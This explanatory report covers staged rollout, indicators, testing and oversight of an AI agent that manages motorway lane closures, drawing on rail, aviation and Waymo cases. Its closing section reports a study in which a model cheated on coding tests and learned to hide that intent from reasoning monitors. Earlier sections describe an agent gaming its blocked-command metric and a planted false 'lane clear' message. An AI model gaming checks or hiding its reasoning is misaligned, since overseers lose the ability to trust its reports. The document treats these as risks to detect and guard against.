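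### From silent running to acting alone

In the first stage, the control-room agent receives live alerts and camera images, but its commands go only to a log. Human operators handle every incident and can't see what the agent would have done. Three months of this would cover about 12,500 incidents, including 5,000 reopenings. Reviewers then watch the footage of every incident in which the agent and the operator disagreed, plus a random sample of those in which they agreed, in case both were wrong.

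Silent running also shows how well operators do the job, which the control room may never have measured. Without that baseline, nobody can tell later whether the agent has made the road safer. But silent running doesn't show how the agent handles the results of its own commands, because traffic responds only to the operator's.

Next, the agent proposes commands and human operators approve them. If that goes well, the agent may set a Red X and lower speed limits without approval, but only for ordinary breakdowns on roads with full camera coverage. It still needs approval to reopen a lane. After that, the motorway operator adds one road or one command at a time, because adding both in the same week would make it hard to tell which had caused a problem. The thresholds below are invented.

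| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | No dangerous command in 5,000 reopenings | A dangerous command restarts the three months |
| Acting after approval | 10,000 proposed closures, none in the wrong lane and fewer than 2 per cent needless | Staff approve a reopening while someone is in the lane |
| Closing lanes alone | A year with fewer late closures than the human baseline | The agent tries a command outside its limits, or late closures pass a monthly limit |
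| Wider authority | The same evidence again for each new road or command | A lane reopens on the agent's command with a person or vehicle in it |

By the 3/n rule, 5,000 reopenings without a dangerous one support an upper limit of about one dangerous reopening in 1,700. That limit is far too weak to justify letting the agent reopen lanes alone. It may be enough for the approval stage, where a person and a safety barrier can still stop a bad command.

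The events in the last column should automatically reduce the agent's authority. Otherwise managers will have to decide on a difficult night, when they may badly want to keep the agent running. The control room also needs enough trained staff to run the previous stage. If it cuts its night shift from four people to one as soon as the agent works alone, it can't return the agent to that stage.

If the agent closes lanes faster than people do, drivers do not benefit from this until the trials end. The operator could reasonably shorten the trials for closures, since a wrong closure mostly causes delays, and keep the long trials for reopenings.

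### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a measured event that happens more often than harm and is believed to predict it. The control room could track four such indicators.

| Indicator | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | The barrier refuses a command from the agent | The count also falls if the agent simply does less |
| Late closure | The Red X appears more than 60 seconds after a vehicle stops | Timing from the radar alert leaves out vehicles the radar missed |
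| Operator override | An operator rejects or reverses a command and records why | A low count can mean a good agent or an inattentive operator |
| Near miss | A driver brakes hard or swerves to avoid a person or vehicle in an open lane | Better cameras find more of them |

After National Highways finished building emergency areas in 2025, it recorded more stops in live lanes than before the work began. The company told the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) that better detection might be one reason. ORR wants a robust analysis because the rise could also mean that more people are stopping in traffic.

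Railways have long counted signals passed at danger, cases where a train goes through a red signal, usually without hitting anything. In October 1999 a driver passed signal SN109 near Paddington at red, and the resulting collision killed 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at danger eight times in the previous six years, according to Lord Cullen's inquiry, but the railway failed to act on those warnings.

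Before relying on an indicator, the operator has to test whether it predicts harm. The operator expects early reopenings to cause only one collision every 25 years, which is too few for this test. It can instead test whether blocked commands predict early reopenings, which are more common than collisions, and then use other evidence to estimate how often an early reopening injures someone.

Even that takes more than one control room. Suppose 50 control rooms use the same agent and average two early reopenings each a year, 100 in total. Researchers rank them by how many commands the barrier blocked per 1,000 reopenings in the previous year. If blocked commands don't predict early reopenings, the top 25 control rooms should have about 50 of them. The probability of those 25 having 61 or more by chance is less than 2 per cent, so that result would be good evidence for the indicator.

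A single operator can test its indicators in a simulator by deliberately making the agent worse, for example by delaying its camera images by 20 seconds. If dangerous reopenings triple but the number of blocked commands stays the same, that number is not a useful indicator of that fault.

The operator also needs to decide how many blocked commands should trigger action. Suppose the barrier normally blocks ten a month. If blocks are independent, chance alone produces 16 or more in about 5 per cent of months, so a year of monthly checks at that limit has a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the limit from 16 to 20 cuts this to 4 per cent but makes a real problem easier to miss. If a bad update doubled the normal rate, the first month's count would reach 16 84 per cent of the time, but would reach 20 only 53 per cent of the time. The operator could use both limits, starting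 a review at 16 and sending the agent back a stage at 20.

### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can become unreliable once people are rewarded for improving it (Goodhart's law). Network Rail's staff responded to injury targets partly by underreporting injuries, and control-room staff could similarly underreport overrides and near misses.

An agent can also distort the figures without any intent to deceive. If the supplier trains it to have fewer commands blocked, it may learn to check lanes more carefully, or it may lower the count by leaving lanes closed and dismissing doubtful alerts. The operator should therefore judge blocked commands together with late closures and the time that empty lanes stay closed, since an agent that avoids acting will make those worse. The operator can also keep one measure, such as a monthly review of randomly selected camera footage, out of the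 supplier's contract and the agent's training.

### Changes that void earlier evidence

A new model version can change how the agent responds to anything, so test results for the old version no longer apply directly. Even a small change to the agent's instructions can have wide effects. For example, adding one sentence about keeping closures short could affect every decision to reopen a road or rail line. A new tool can make previously harmless behavior dangerous. An agent that repeats a request when it gets no answer might do little damage with a messaging tool but a lot with one that changes signals.

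Changes to a road can affect an agent's safety even if the agent stays the same. For example, an agent using an old map could mistake a car parked safely in one of National Highways' new emergency areas for a car stopped in a live lane. During the roadworks for these areas, the company switched off much of the technology on the affected motorways, including up to 14 per cent of its equipment between January and April 2025. Evidence from before the roadworks did not cover the new layout or the months when equipment was switched off.

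The writers of a safety case can keep it current by recording the conditions under which each piece of evidence holds, such as the model version, instructions, tools and map. When one of these changes, software marks every claim that depends on it as unsupported until someone rechecks it. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed also connecting the argument to data from the running system. If late closures became common, reviewers could then see that month that the claim that they are rare no longer held, instead of finding out at the next annual review.

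Engineers use regression tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. In conventional software, they can often run only the tests that exercise the changed code. That doesn't work for a new language model, because nobody can say which of its responses have changed. The control room should rerun all its tests, starting with every incident that has ever been handled badly, and add a random sample of ordinary incidents and some new ones that the supplier has never seen.

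About 1,500 simulated incidents would give a 95 per cent chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 500 incidents. If each incident involves four interventions and each intervention takes a minute to simulate, 100 copies of the simulator could run them all in an hour. The new version could then process about 1,900 real incidents over two weeks without acting on them, while the old version stayed in charge.

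An operator also has to check that a repair has worked on the road. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, but some of Waymo's cars drove past. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that more than half of the known violations came after the company released a software fix in late 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether the fix failed. The fix clearly didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. If the cars met three times as many school buses after the update as before, most of the violations could still have come afterwards even if the fix had halved the rate of violations per bus.

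### What to ask of a supplier

Waymo writes its own driving software and decides when to update it. A motorway operator may rent its agent from a supplier that can change the agent remotely, so the operator needs a contract that gives it control over updates.

The supplier should run a fixed version and give notice, perhaps 30 days, before replacing it. The notice should cover any hidden instructions and filters the supplier has added, since these affect the agent's behaviour as much as the operator's own instructions do. The operator needs a test copy of the new version, and the old one must stay available so the control room can return to it within minutes. The supplier should also pass on faults found by its other customers. If a port in Rotterdam discovers that the agent ignores alerts containing a particular character, the control room needs to know that day.

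An urgent security fix can't wait 30 days, because attackers may already be using the flaw. The operator could install it at once and require approval for all the agent's commands until the tests are finished.

A large AI company may refuse to do all this for one road operator. The operator could then run a model on its own computers, where no supplier can change it, but would have to find and fix faults itself. If it can accept neither arrangement, it should limit the agent to giving advice.

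### When the cameras or signs fail

On 2 April 2025 a fault affected every National Highways camera in the country, except those in the Dartford and Hindhead tunnels, and later every emergency roadside telephone. The fault lasted three and a half hours. National Highways reduced speeds and sent out patrols, according to ORR.

National Highways recorded 280 outages in 2025 on motorways with no hard shoulder. Power cuts caused 207 and system outages the other 73. Many had little effect on drivers. In July the company spent 31 days on planned maintenance of DYNAC, its traffic management system, but only one outage, from 11 p.m. to 5.30 a.m., affected technology that road users depend on. A national system outage in October lasted more than six days and affected no roadside equipment. The number and length of outages are therefore poor indicators of danger by themselves.

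A much smaller failure on the M25 in June may be more worrying for agent safety. A power cut affected radar, traffic sensors, signs, signals and cameras along about 1.3 kilometres of motorway for nearly 34 hours. Estimates of how well radar and cameras compensate for each other's failures often assume that they fail independently, but a shared power supply can make them fail together.

Some equipment is unavailable even on an ordinary day. In December 2025 message signs were available 89.1 per cent of the time, against a target of 95 per cent. The signals that show speed limits and the Red X were available 94.2 per cent of the time, cameras 97.9 per cent and stopped-vehicle radar 98.5 per cent. If the failures were independent, all four would be working together at a given place about 81 per cent of the time. Shared failures make the actual figure higher, but it can't exceed the message signs'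 89 per cent. An agent should therefore confirm that a Red X has appeared instead of assuming that its command worked.

| What fails | What the agent should do | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Keep every Red X, close lanes on radar alerts and propose no reopenings | Patrols inspect the lanes, and operators reopen them on the patrols' report |
| Radar | Lower speed limits and propose no reopenings | Operators search for stopped vehicles on camera |
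| Signs and signals | Give no further commands and list every open incident | Patrols and police close lanes on the road itself |
| The agent itself | Nothing, so a separate timer has to raise the alarm | Operators handle every incident |

An operator who takes over from the agent during a camera outage can't see the road either, and depends on patrols for information. About 20 of the invented control room's incidents would happen during an outage as long as April's. National Highways' traffic officers took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds to reach an incident in December 2025, and would probably take longer if every incident needed an officer at once.

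If the cameras fail, the agent might also rely on a substitute, such as a driver's message, as proof that a lane is clear. An attacker could exploit this by sending a false message. The agent's operating limits should list the equipment that must be working before each command, and software separate from the agent should enforce them. Testers can practise these failures on a simulated road, and the operator can rehearse them with staff during planned maintenance.

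Pendleton and colleagues point out that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, since AI needs power, data centres and telecommunications. A regional power cut could disable the signs and the agent at the same time. The timer that reports when the agent stops transmitting therefore needs its own power supply and connection to the control room.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026 some of its cars passed signs for closed ramps and entered active lane closures, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The company paused freeway rides nationwide in May, recalled its software in June and began returning to freeways in late July with an update meant to fix the problem.

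On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while workers cleared crash debris. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, as Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

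The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred them from freeways there on 11 November. By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

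One recall concerned cars that entered a closed freeway lane and kept driving. Hale (2026) counts 11 such entries in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo was still working on the fix. The other recall concerned how cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

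None of the freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury, so the DMV in effect acted on a leading indicator rather than on casualty figures, which would have given it no reason to act. Waymo's favourable comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it can't show how the cars behave around workers in a closed lane. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also said that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

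The regulator took six days, which is fast for a government department, but a rule agreed in advance could have worked faster. If Waymo had committed in July to stop driverless freeway rides after the next entry into an active closure, those rides would have ended on 5 November, before the encounter with the highway patrol.

To resume driving on California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed for, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will then decide, but it has given no timetable. The reported conditions include no pass mark, so outsiders may find it hard to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

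A pass mark would be possible. If the unrepaired fleet entered closed lanes three times a month on average, it would go a month without doing so only 5 per cent of the time. One such month after a repair would therefore suggest that the repair had helped, but wouldn't show that the problem had gone. Waymo can't collect this evidence with driverless cars while they are off the freeways, but it is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel. In effect, it has gone back a stage on freeways while keeping its full authority on city streets.

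Suspending only the freeway service was a proportionate response, because the same hazard had returned after a repair and it threatened road workers who gain nothing from the rides. The suspension does mean that passengers take longer trips on surface streets, and some will presumably switch to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Nobody has shown whether it will prevent more injuries than it causes.

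### Reporting and independent investigation

Aviation collects reports of many events that hurt nobody. British rules require pilots, controllers and engineers to report a long list of occurrences, including near collisions, within 72 hours. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. The regulator usually waives the penalty for people who report their own unintentional violations within ten days, so they have less reason to hide mistakes.

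Independent bodies investigate the serious cases. Britain set up its Rail Accident Investigation Branch in 2005, after Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Paddington crash recommended one. Like its counterpart for air accidents, it can demand evidence, publishes its findings, and aims to prevent accidents rather than assign blame.

Rules for AI require less. The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Only incidents that cause serious harm count, so a supplier would probably not have to report an agent that reopened a lane beside an officer but hurt nobody. The supplier also investigates its own system, although the authorities can intervene. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents, but its definition focuses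 on catastrophic risks, stolen models and loss of control. NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles covers crashes, so it does not apply when a car drives through roadworks without hitting anything.

Suppliers can fairly say that they understand their systems better than any outsider. Air accident investigators likewise know less about an aircraft than its manufacturer does, so they bring in the manufacturer's engineers but keep control of the investigation and the report. AI companies can also be slow to tell the people affected what their own investigations found. Philadelphia's police, for example, waited more than two months to learn about a false murder tip.

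The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles in Britain, but their remit does not cover control rooms. The motorway operator could close this gap by agreeing that an outside body will investigate every early reopening, whether or not anyone is hurt. Investigators would need a record of the agent's inputs, instructions, commands and software version. They would also need the model, because they may have to rerun the incident hundreds of times to see how often the agent fails. A supplier that deletes old versions after three months could destroy the main evidence.

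### Whether written reasoning can serve as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Monitoring this reasoning is attractive because it can reveal a bad plan before any command reaches the road. For example, a supervisor might read that the agent plans to skip the camera check because the queue is growing, and stop the agent.

But training can teach a model to leave important information out of its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such reasoning, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

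A control room could easily mistake such a change for progress. Suppose its agent takes 100 shortcuts a year, and a monitor catches every one mentioned in the agent's reasoning. If the agent leaves out 10 of them before an update and 40 afterwards, the number caught falls by a third, from 90 to 60, although the agent still takes 100. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with the model's reasoning as the indicator.

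Baker and colleagues studied coding tasks, so their result may not carry over to control rooms. They also found that without such a penalty, reading the model's reasoning revealed much more cheating than checking its actions alone. An admission in the reasoning therefore gives the operator good cause for alarm, but its absence isn't evidence of safety. To clear the agent, the operator needs records the agent doesn't write, such as signal-change times and camera footage of the lane.

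The control room can measure how often its agent's written reasoning leaves out information the agent acted on. Testers plant a false message saying that the lane is clear, find the runs in which the agent acts on it, and count how many of those runs mention the message in the reasoning. They should repeat the test after every update. They should also ask the supplier whether any training penalised the written reasoning, and whether customers receive the full text. Some suppliers provide only a summary, which can omit a sentence that would have warned the operator.
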